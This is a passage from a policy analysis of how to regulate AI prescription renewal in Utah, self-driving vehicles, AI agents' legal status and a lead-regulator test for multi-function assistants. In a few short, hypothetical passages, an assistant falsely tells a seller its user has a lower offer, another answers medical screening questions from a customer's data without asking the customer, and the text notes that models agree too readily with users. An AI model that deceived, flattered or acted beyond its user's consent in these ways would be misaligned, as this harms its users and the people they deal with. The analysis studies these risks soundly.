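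Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, in which its AI and the human clinicians agreed on the leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and on treatment in 99.2%. The company's chief executive and a co-founder co-wrote the study. More importantly, diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-standing prescription is still safe. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that an analysis in JAMA Health Forum also found that the evidence from before the launch was limited, but that the safeguards were meaningful.

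#### Device or medical practice

Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Bressman argues that the software is a device under the FDA's guidance.

Bressman has the better argument, at least for the later phases. Once the software sends renewals to pharmacies before a doctor has seen them, it does more than make recommendations to a professional. The first phase is less clear, since a doctor approves every renewal. Even in that phase, the software itself questions the patient, and a doctor working through a long queue of renewals may rely on it heavily.

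Software can be a device and also do work that needs a medical licence, so FDA may have authority over Doctronic even if Doctronic practises medicine. FDA has not pursued the question. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that the agency declined to comment on the pilot because the issue was outside its purview. Utah's office maintains that its agreements do not interfere with FDA's authority. The state has therefore left the question of that authority to Doctronic, which says its software falls under state law.

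#### The medical board's objection

In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. The 11 of 14 board members who signed it complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, because the patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. Without reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

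The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The doctor's review dealt with the immediate risk, but the board was worried because the pilot was designed to phase out that review. In May, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the call for suspension.

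Classifying software as a practitioner also does not guarantee that doctors will assess it. In this dispute, officials waived the licensing rules without needing the board's consent. The board has since formed a working group that meets regularly with the AI office to discuss proposals.

#### Missing records and disclaimers

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not the patient's kidney function, blood pressure or recent hospital notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that the missing information matters most for long-term conditions, which Doctronic's service mainly treats. It still recommends only that the company encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment.

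The office reasoned that a strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, perhaps 22% of Utah adults. The list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and human clinicians also often approve renewals with little information. The comparison with clinicians is fair up to a point, but a human may be able to get the missing information on the spot. Drug Topics (2026) gives the example of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. A pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure before dispensing the drug, while Doctronic's AI cannot.

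The memorandum also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had no doctor–patient relationship with users. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic was therefore telling regulators that it practised medicine while telling customers that it was not their doctor. The office proposed removing these protections for renewals. It also wanted extra questions and doctor's visits for patients on blood thinners, and wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, taken off the list of drugs. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug.

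#### Results so far

About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its AI and the reviewing clinicians disagreed, and rated the risk in each as minor to moderate at most. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, adds that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the AI tended to be too cautious.

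These results are encouraging but weak. Doctors checked every renewal, so they could catch dangerous mistakes before patients received the drugs. A doctor and the AI could also agree and both be wrong, particularly if neither had seen the patient's recent test results. The office itself had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

An outside team that tried to misuse the software found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that controlled drugs remained blocked. But someone trying to obtain a drug by deception is not a typical user, so that conclusion is weak evidence about the risk of deliberate misuse.

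In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Its original term ran until October 2026, and the state can grant up to two 12-month extensions.

### Nolla Health and AI diagnosis

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, health-law professor Michelle Mello considers most of the drugs Doctronic handles low risk but warns that approval of one use can quickly lead to much wider use. Utah had already allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion's AI may not prescribe antipsychotics and must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts or signs of mania.

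In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI start treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three new pilots, for first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

Nolla Health runs the acne pilot through an app that costs $4.99 a month. A customer scans their face and fills in a medical history, and the AI scores the severity of the acne and chooses among eight approved topical treatments. The AI must not treat anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

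TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) sets out the review phases:

| Phase | Prescriptions | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| 2 | For the next 400 patients | Every week, after the AI has sent the prescriptions |
| 3 | All later ones | Every month, for at least 10% of prescriptions |

Utah's office adds that two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first phase. To advance, the AI must agree with doctors in at least 95% of cases and never miss a condition that should have stopped it from treating the patient. A severe adverse event returns the service to full human review.

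Nolla's AI does more of a doctor's work than Doctronic's, since it makes a diagnosis and chooses a drug, but its mistakes should usually be less serious. Nolla's chief executive says the side effects of its eight treatments are limited to local irritation or dryness. If Doctronic's AI missed an interaction with a blood thinner, the patient could die. A regulator that judged risk only by how independently the software works would therefore wrongly rank Nolla's pilot as the more dangerous of the two.

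The number of prescriptions reviewed is small for detecting rare errors. If doctors find no dangerous prescription among the first 100, the true rate could still be about 3%, and if they find none among 500, it could still be about 0.6%. This may be acceptable for acne creams, but the state would need many more reviewed cases for drugs that can cause fatal bleeding.

Federal law still applies to Nolla's pilot under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), as it does with Doctronic, so the pilot does not settle FDA's role either.

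### Proposals to license AI

Utah's agreements are temporary and each covers one company. Several proposals would replace such waivers with a permanent licence.

#### A licence modelled on a doctor's

Bressman and colleagues propose licensing medical AI in stages modelled on a doctor's career, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An AI system would first pass tests of defined competencies, then work under supervision in an accredited health system, as a junior doctor does in a residency. Its licence would specify which tasks it could perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide whether to use it within those limits.

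The system would be retested every year on updated tests, and regulators could require a fix, restrict its licence or revoke it. Legal responsibility would depend on how independently the system worked. The supervising clinician and institution would be responsible for high-risk work, while developers would become liable for lower-risk work that the system did with more autonomy.

Ideally, the proposal would create a federal licensing board. Existing bodies could also share the work, with the FDA assessing systems before use and state medical boards handling discipline, so developers would not need separate assessments in all 50 states. Bressman compares Utah's approach with American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report exposed wide differences between medical schools and led to common standards.

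#### The Cicero Institute's model bill

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a Cicero Institute draft that states can adopt, would give state officials more power. It would license the company operating the AI as a new type of healthcare provider. Class A licences would cover services that rely on the state's authority over medical practice instead of FDA clearance. Class B would cover systems that the FDA has cleared, and Class C would cover non-diagnostic therapy, coaching and monitoring. Each licence would also specify how independently the AI may work.

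Some of the draft's rules address risks that device review largely does not cover. The company would owe patients a duty of loyalty, could not show advertisements during a consultation, and would have to keep records of each software version for two years. Officials could check whether its AI sent patients to affiliated businesses unusually often.

Other provisions of the Cicero draft favour quick approval. If officials missed the deadline for deciding on an application, usually 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence after swearing that it met the minimum requirements. The FDA also loses control of a combination product's designation if it misses a deadline, but that default only determines which centre will review the product. The provisional licence would let an AI start treating patients before officials had decided whether it was safe enough.

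Federal law is the larger difficulty. A state can decide who may practise medicine, but calling software a service does not remove it from the FDA's authority if it meets the federal definition of a device. The draft limits several of its powers to what federal law allows, so a Class A licence might not be enough to operate lawfully.

#### Bills in Iowa, Idaho and Congress

Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, introduced by Representative David Schweikert, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber under federal law. The FDA would have to clear or approve the system, and Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that state law would also have to authorise it to prescribe the drug involved.

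Requiring both approvals is sensible because the FDA can examine the software while the state decides what work it may do. The bill was still in committee in April 2026 and faces the same January 2027 deadline as the AI LEAD Act. Bressman infers from the bill that current law is at least unsettled. This is reasonable, though sponsors sometimes propose bills to confirm what they believe the law already allows.

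### FDA and clinical competency

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI in medical devices. The agency is considering both the technology's "unique risks" and its potential benefits for patient care, according to *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026).

Regulators could assess a system's competency. The FDA normally asks whether software performs a specified function. A competency assessment would presumably test whether the system can handle a type of clinical work, including unfamiliar cases, much as examiners assess a trainee doctor. This would resemble the first stage of the licence that Bressman and colleagues propose.

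Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and worry about confusion between regulators. The concern is reasonable, since states decide who may practise medicine. But FDA has to judge whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use. If a device is intended to renew prescriptions, that judgement surely includes whether it can recognise when a renewal is unsafe. FDA would have a weaker claim to authority if it treated a competency assessment as permission to prescribe.

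In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments on its approach. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based FDA oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Dinsmore adds that the association prefers AI that supports doctors to AI that replaces them. Its members have an economic interest in that preference, but the Utah board's concern about missing clinical information holds regardless of who benefits.

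### What each classification misses

Device review and licensing are good at catching different failures of an AI that renews prescriptions:

| Possible failure | Device review | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| It overlooks a known drug interaction | Can test many cases before sale | Can investigate after a complaint |
| An update makes it less cautious | Can require a new review of significant changes | May not notice until the next test |
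| Someone tricks it with a false prescription | Can require security testing | Has little experience of attacks on software |
| It favours an affiliated pharmacy | Has little to examine if the drug is suitable | Can enforce a duty of loyalty |
| It renews a drug for years without a check-up | Can test whether it follows its instructions | Can require regular visits to a doctor |

Device review works best when the maker can specify the task in advance. It is less useful for judging whether a system behaves responsibly across thousands of varied conversations, or whether a clinic supervises it properly. Whether device review applies depends on what the company says its product is for, as with the drug rules that NJOY avoided.

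Licensing deals better with conduct and supervision, but software differs from doctors in important ways. A fault in Doctronic's software could affect everyone who renews the same drug on the same day, whereas a careless doctor harms their own patients. Examinations are also less informative about software. Bressman warns that generative models may do well on test questions yet invent facts, agree too readily with users or behave unpredictably in practice. A medical board can threaten a doctor's livelihood, but it can influence software only through the company that runs it.

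An annual test would suit an AI especially poorly if its developer updated it every few weeks, because the system treating patients in December might differ substantially from the one that passed in January. Doctors also change over a year, but less abruptly.

### What a joint scheme would need

Utah has suggested to its medical board that FDA would evaluate an AI's "training", while the state would monitor a digital residency and enforce the rules afterwards. This uses the strengths of both regulators, but the state would need to know exactly which version FDA had evaluated. A significant update would have to go back to FDA before the state let the AI continue at the same level of independence.

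The process would therefore be less orderly than the one for cultured meat, which passes from FDA to USDA only once, because each significant update would return an AI to the first regulator while patients were still using it. FDA and the states would need to share incident reports continuously, so that if doctors in one state found that an AI was missing signs of internal bleeding, other states would not have to discover the fault separately.

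Either regulator should be able to stop the AI from treating patients, because each could discover a danger the other missed. European law gives medicines authorities a similar power when a notified body reviews a drug-coated stent. The scheme would also need a procedure for resuming the service, or one cautious state could delay a useful correction everywhere. A licensed company with adequate insurance would have to be responsible for the AI's decisions.

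Even this scheme might miss the invented subscription assistant. The assistant requests a renewal but does not decide whether the customer should keep taking the tablets, so it is probably neither a medical device nor a practitioner. Suppose it sends the request to a service like Doctronic's and uses the customer's messages and calendar to answer the questions about side effects itself. The renewal service would be making a medical decision from answers the customer never gave. FDA or a state could require the customer to answer personally, but only if it had thought to test the service with another company's agent answering the questions.

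## Treating software as the driver, the legal agent or a person

Road law has long had a division like the one in American medicine. It treats the vehicle as a product, which must have working brakes and lights, and the driver as a person, who must hold a licence and obey the speed limit. In the United States, the federal government sets standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers. A self-driving car doesn't fit this division because its software is part of the product and also does the driving. Britain and California have responded by making a company legally responsible for how the software drives. Some lawyers have asked whether software could also be its user's legal agent, or even a person in its own right.

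### Who counts as the driver

In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, how federal standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and NHTSA checks compliance through its own tests but does not approve cars before sale. Many standards required a control or warning light to be within the driver's reach or sight. The regulations defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering controls, and Google's car had no such occupant.

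NHTSA (2016) replied in February that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver, because it was more reasonable to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing ...". But the brake standard still required a foot control, which software cannot use. NHTSA agreed that warning lights need only be visible to the software, but it had no test for whether a light is "visible" to a computer, so it could not conclude that the car complied. Google would still need exemptions or new rules, since an agency cannot use an interpretation to change the plain words of a standard.

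The letter also left open the much larger question of who is responsible for bad driving, such as running a red light. It settled only what "driver" meant in some equipment rules.

### Britain's scheme for self-driving vehicles

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers both the vehicle and its driving. The scheme has four parts:

1. **Authorisation.** The transport secretary authorises a vehicle if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. Officials judge this for particular places and conditions, so a car might pass on motorways and fail in city centres.
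2. **A responsible company.** Under section 6 of the Act, each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times.
3. **Immunity for the person in the seat.** Someone who is in a position to take control, but is not driving, is the "user-in-charge". Under section 47, that person commits no offence because of the way the car drives itself.
4. **An operator licence.** If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Section 12 gives the operator general responsibility for detecting problems on the way and responding to them. The operator must also be competent, of good repute and financially sound.

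*The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a summary by the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, adds that the safety benchmark is a "careful and competent" human driver. The authorisation must also specify how to switch the self-driving feature on and off.

The responsible company is accountable for how the vehicle drives and is named on a public register, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. Officials can fine the company, order it to fix a fault, or suspend the vehicle's authorisation, but it does not receive a traffic conviction.

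Responsibility then depends on what went wrong:

| What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | The authorised self-driving entity |
| The car asks the user-in-charge to take over, but they ignore the request and it commits an offence | The user-in-charge, once the time allowed for taking over has passed |
| An empty taxi breaks down and blocks a junction | The licensed operator |
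| The car injures someone while driving itself | The insurer, which can then claim against whoever was at fault |

Naming one company in advance avoids much of the difficulty that the Singapore lawyers found with AI agents, where someone in any of seven roles could be responsible. A camera supplier, a software firm and a carmaker may still argue about which of them caused a mistake, but the authorities can act against the registered company before that is settled.

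The separate operator licence is sensible because supervision can fail even when the driving software is good. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, during which Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Better software might have prevented the stops, but inspecting the cars would not have revealed that the company had too few people answering the phone. Companies that sell AI assistants usually have no equivalent of the operator. If an assistant makes a payment at night, the customer may be asleep and nobody at the provider may be watching.

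#### Two routes to a London robotaxi

Most of the British scheme is not yet in force. The transport secretary cannot authorise vehicles until a statement of safety principles takes effect. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the consultation on ten draft principles was due to close on 9 September 2026, and that the government expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Until then, pilot services rely on a 2018 law. Under that law, the government lists vehicles that can safely drive themselves, and the insurer is liable if a listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, as the government's guidance *Automated passenger service permits local authority and transport body roles* explains.

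A permit scheme for automated taxis and buses opened on 15 May 2026. When Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service on 3 September, no operator in the city had completed even the first stage of the permit process. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that the two companies chose an ordinary private hire licence instead. A licensed driver therefore sits behind the wheel and stays legally responsible even while software drives the car.

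The companies' choice of licence therefore determines whether the person in the seat is responsible for what the software does. Holding the driver responsible is reasonable as a temporary arrangement if the driver is alert and has time to intervene. It is harsher when the software makes a sudden mistake, because the driver did not design the software and may have only a second to correct the error.

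Transport for London (TfL) licenses ordinary taxis and private hire cars, but under the permit scheme the government approves driverless services and needs only TfL's consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for the government to transfer this power to TfL. The committee has a point, because TfL can object only once, when its consent is sought, and problems such as blocked bus lanes may appear only after the service has begun.

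### Traffic notices and permits in California

A police officer who stops a driverless car has no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead. Under the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) memo *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can leave the notice in the car with its registration papers. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believed the car was putting people at risk of injury.

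The notice is weaker than a ticket. The California State Assembly points out that it carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV relies on each company to report its own violations. A company can lose its permit for failing to forward a notice, but only if the DMV finds out that the notice existed.

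The DMV has more influence through the permit. Until this year its only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit, which it was reluctant to do. When cars run by the company Cruise blocked emergency crews in 2023, officials negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in its fleet. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle knocked her into its path, and the DMV withdrew the company's driverless permit. The rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also let the DMV restrict the size of a company's fleet and the locations, speeds and weather in which it operates. Before a company can apply to deploy ordinary cars, the rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Utah phases out doctors' reviews of AI prescriptions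 in a similar way, though its samples are far smaller.

The DMV used these powers on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's cars from California's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and that similar incidents had continued despite corrective action. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo had already had to halt freeway rides in the state once that year.

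The DMV restricted every Waymo car at once but let the service keep running on ordinary streets, even though the incidents on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. Ticketing one car would have been a poor response to a fault that the whole fleet probably shared. A regulator could restrict an AI assistant similarly, for example by suspending its transfers from savings accounts while still letting it book taxis. The assistant would first need a permit that the regulator could amend, and most assistants do not have one.

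### Why software is not a legal agent

The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, requires both the principal and the agent to be persons, and the agent must agree to act under the principal's control. According to its commentary, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent because it is an instrument of whoever uses it.

The company that runs the program could still be the customer's legal agent. Stanford Law School explains that a court might then apply the doctrine of apparent authority, which binds a principal if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has permission to act. It could be very important for AI assistants, because a shop sees the order but cannot know what the customer told the assistant. A customer can also ratify an unauthorised purchase, for example by keeping the goods.

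#### Contracts made by electronic agents

American legislators found another way to make automated purchases binding. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no human knew about it or read its terms. Despite the name, the law treats an electronic agent as a tool.

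The drafters assumed that these programs would stay within preset instructions. But they foresaw that software might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could then adapt the definition.

AI assistants can form contracts for their users, a point Stanford Law School calls well settled. But the model law mainly removes the objection that no human took part. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and whether a mistake allows someone to cancel.

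The model law's rule on mistakes protects a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 and gets no chance to correct it. It does not apply if the shopper's own assistant orders 100 by mistake, because no individual made the error. The shopper would then probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy or the assistant provider's terms of service.

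### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A business is even less able to disclaim responsibility for software it uses to deal with customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to pay.

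Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 he ruled that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

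The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. Air Canada also explained its argument poorly, so Rivers had little to rebut. He was still clearly right. An airline would normally be responsible if a human employee gave the same wrong answer at a ticket desk, and it should not escape that responsibility by replacing the employee with software. Identifying the responsible party was easy in this case because the airline had put the chatbot on its own website. It is harder when a customer's assistant, running on another company's model, misleads a shop.

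### The case for limited legal personhood

Air Canada's argument failed because the chatbot was not a legal person, but legislators could make software one. A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies qualify without being conscious, so an AI system would not have to be conscious either.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of paying for damage caused by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" who would have to pay for the damage themselves. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. By October 2020 Parliament had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

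Academics have kept the idea alive. Herbosch, who thinks existing tort law mostly suffices, cites a 2021 article by Alicia Lai that proposes personhood for AI systems on the model of the corporation. More recent proposals tend to break personhood into parts:

- Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat it as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can hand out separately. A legislature could, for instance, create an entity that people can make contracts with and that courts can penalise, without deciding whether it is conscious.
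- O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Developers would have to build agents that refuse to break important laws.
- The three-tier classification in *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) likewise offers something between property and full personhood.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, first circulated in 2024, Salib and Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and bring claims for injury, so that the systems would have something to lose from a conflict with humans. Their argument is about systems much more independent than an assistant that books taxis, and it depends on those systems having lasting goals that property would help them achieve.

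Some American states have ruled out personhood for software, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Utah lets software renew prescriptions but forbids its public bodies to recognise that software as a person.

#### The problem of the empty wallet

Critics object that personhood would protect the companies behind AI from liability. A provider could set up its assistant as a separate legal person with only $100, and anyone who won a large claim against the assistant could collect only that amount. Businesses already use underfunded subsidiaries in this way, and courts only occasionally make the parent company pay.

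Supporters reply that the law could require every electronic person to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of money. This would answer much of the objection, at least up to the limit of the policy, but it would also remove most of the reason for creating an electronic person. Britain's 2018 law makes an insurer pay for accidents that self-driving cars cause, and the car is still property. Legislators could similarly require the provider of an AI assistant to insure it, which would give victims somebody to claim from without changing the assistant's legal status.

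The source of compensation also affects safety. If the provider pays, it has a reason to fix the assistant. If an insurer pays, rising premiums may still give the provider a reason to do so. Taking the money from the assistant's own account does little for safety unless the provider has to refill it.

Limited liability is also easier to justify when the victim chose to deal with the AI. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a patient who does not know that a hospital is using AI. A business that chooses to trade with an electronic person could check its insurance first and refuse to deal with it. The patient has no such opportunity, and neither does a pedestrian.

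Personhood would be most useful if nobody else could be found to answer for an agent, such as when someone releases a program that pays for its own computing and then disappears. Courts would then at least have a defendant whose assets they could seize. But that case is narrow, and a court that could find the program's account could perhaps freeze it without making the program a person, as courts already do with property whose owner is unknown.

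### Judging conduct without intentions

Continuing to treat software as property also causes a problem, because many legal rules depend on what someone meant to do. Fraud, for example, normally requires an intention to deceive. If an assistant falsely tells a seller that its user has a lower offer, the user may not know about the lie, and the software may have no intentions at all. A court that read the law strictly might then find no fraud, even though a human negotiator who told the same lie could be liable.

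In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin propose solving this with objective standards. A court would ask whether the software behaved as a reasonable person would have in the same situation, or would presume that it intended the foreseeable results of its actions. Responsibility would fall on the people and companies that build or use it. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one, which is close to the reasoning in the Air Canada case.

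It is debatable whether AI systems lack intentions, since some plan over many steps and pursue goals persistently. An objective standard would spare courts from deciding this. British officials, for example, can compare a self-driving car's driving with that of a careful and competent driver without deciding whether the car had intentions.

But driving is an unusually favourable case, because millions of people do it and examiners and courts have judged their driving for about a century. There is no comparable standard for a general assistant that manages someone's medicines, money and diary, because few people have had a human assistant who did all three. Software also fails differently from people. It may compare 300 savings accounts correctly and then treat an obviously fake email as genuine, so a court would have to decide whether its strengths in one task excuse a mistake in another.

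The standard would still work well for the invented subscription assistant. A careful person would have checked the notice period on the savings account before relying on that account to pay the pharmacy, so a court could find fault with the order of the assistant's steps. But the customer would first have to sue, which may not be worthwhile over two days without tablets.

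## Applying a lead-regulator test to AI agents

A regulator could examine the assistant before any customer had to sue, but a pharmacy regulator, a financial regulator and a taxi licensing authority would each see only part of its work. Legislators could try the FDA's method for stents, in which one centre leads and consults the others.

### The adapted test

The test could run as follows:

1. The provider lists the agent's functions, including what the agent can do through accounts that customers connect.
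2. Officials rank the functions by how much each contributes to the agent's intended purpose.
3. The regulator of the top function becomes the lead regulator. It deals with the provider and decides whether the agent can go on sale.
4. The lead consults the regulators of the other functions before it decides, and again before the provider makes a significant change.

If officials could not rank the functions with reasonable certainty, they could use FDA's fallbacks: follow the precedent of similar agents that already had a lead regulator or, if there were none, choose the regulator with the most expertise in the most serious safety questions. FDA explained in the Federal Register that only a small subset of combination products need these fallbacks. Agents would probably need them far more often, because booking a taxi and renewing a prescription are as unrelated as correcting vision and treating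 glaucoma.

FDA can match each part of a product to one centre because each part has one mode of action. A single function of an AI agent, however, can fall under several regulators. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data from a streaming service, which could concern the FCA, the ICO, Ofcom and the CMA. According to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the four regulators made the same point about a retail assistant. Data protection law applies to almost everything an assistant does but is rarely the main concern for any one function, so under this test the ICO would always be consulted and might never lead.

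### The subscription assistant, with invented figures

Suppose the company sells its assistant in London, and customers give it a million tasks a month. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Function | Regulator | Tasks a month | Serious mistakes | Average harm per mistake | Expected harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking taxis | Transport for London | 600,000 | 600 | £10 | £6,000 |
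| Moving savings | FCA | 300,000 | 150 | £200 | £30,000 |
| Renewing prescriptions | Pharmacy regulator | 100,000 | 100 | £1,500 | £150,000 |

Expected harm is the number of mistakes multiplied by the average harm, with injuries converted into money.

Three fairly reasonable measures of contribution could produce three different lead regulators for the same software. If officials measure share of use, taxis come first with 60% of tasks, so Transport for London leads and decides whether the software can safely request blood-pressure tablets. If they measure expected harm, prescriptions come first with £150,000 of the £186,000 total, or about 81%, so the pharmacy regulator leads. Officials could also ask customers which function they would least like to lose. If most chose savings transfers, the FCA would lead.

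The first and last steps of FDA's algorithm can conflict in the same way, because the first concerns benefit and the last concerns safety. Here the first step produces a clear result, 60% against 30%, so officials would never reach the safety step. This matters less at FDA, where every centre reviews medical products for safety, than it does here, because Transport for London does not review medicines.

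Agents therefore need the opposite order, with harm first. But the ranking by harm is fragile. If a mistake with tablets cost less than £300 on average, savings transfers would rank first and the FCA would lead. The £1,500 average might also come from 99 harmless delays and one stroke that costs £150,000. If such strokes happen randomly, averaging one a month, about 37% of months will have none. A ranking based on a single month's records would then have more than a one-in-three chance of putting savings first.

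The result also depends on how officials attribute the mistakes. Suppose half of the prescription mistakes begin with a failed payment, like the one that left the customer without tablets. If officials count those as savings mistakes, £75,000 moves from prescriptions to savings transfers. Savings transfers then account for £105,000 and prescriptions for £75,000, so the lead regulator changes even though the assistant's behaviour does not. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, which depends on a causal link to the system. An agent's model, tools and settings may together cause harm without any one of them clearly failing.

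Still, having a lead regulator may matter more than which one it is. A regulator responsible for the whole assistant would have a reason to test what happens when a failed transfer holds up a prescription. One of the three functions can feed into another in six ways, so officials could test them all. An assistant with 20 functions has 380 such combinations, so officials would have to concentrate on those most likely to hurt someone.

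### Objections to the test

#### Agents have no fixed purpose

"Keep things running" is a purpose of a sort, but it does not help anyone rank taxis against tablets.

Even narrower AI systems are hard to classify by use. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively place nearly 40% of 106 AI uses in the AI Act's risk categories. Legislators had not yet finished the Act at the time, but Gardhouse and colleagues also give more recent examples of unclear cases, such as whether an agent that trains a company's own staff counts as a high-risk educational system.

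Officials could avoid the problem by ranking what the agent is able to do rather than its intended purpose. A provider may not know what customers will ask for, but it knows whether the assistant is connected to a bank. This fits Gardhouse and colleagues' argument that an agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and setting.

A list of abilities works well for an assistant with a fixed menu of connected services, but badly for one with a web browser, which can attempt almost anything a person can do on a website. The provider of a browser agent would have to block some kinds of task, as Meta has done with financial accounts in the British version of Muse, and list what remained. Someone would also have to check that the blocks worked.

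#### Functions change

An assistant can gain new abilities overnight. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under British financial regulation as their systems gain such abilities.

Suppose the company adds email, and customers soon use the assistant to send two million messages a month. Email then makes up two-thirds of all tasks, but no authority licenses people to write emails. A test based on use would have to skip the most-used function. Ranking functions by harm avoids this problem, but adding a function could still change which regulator leads.

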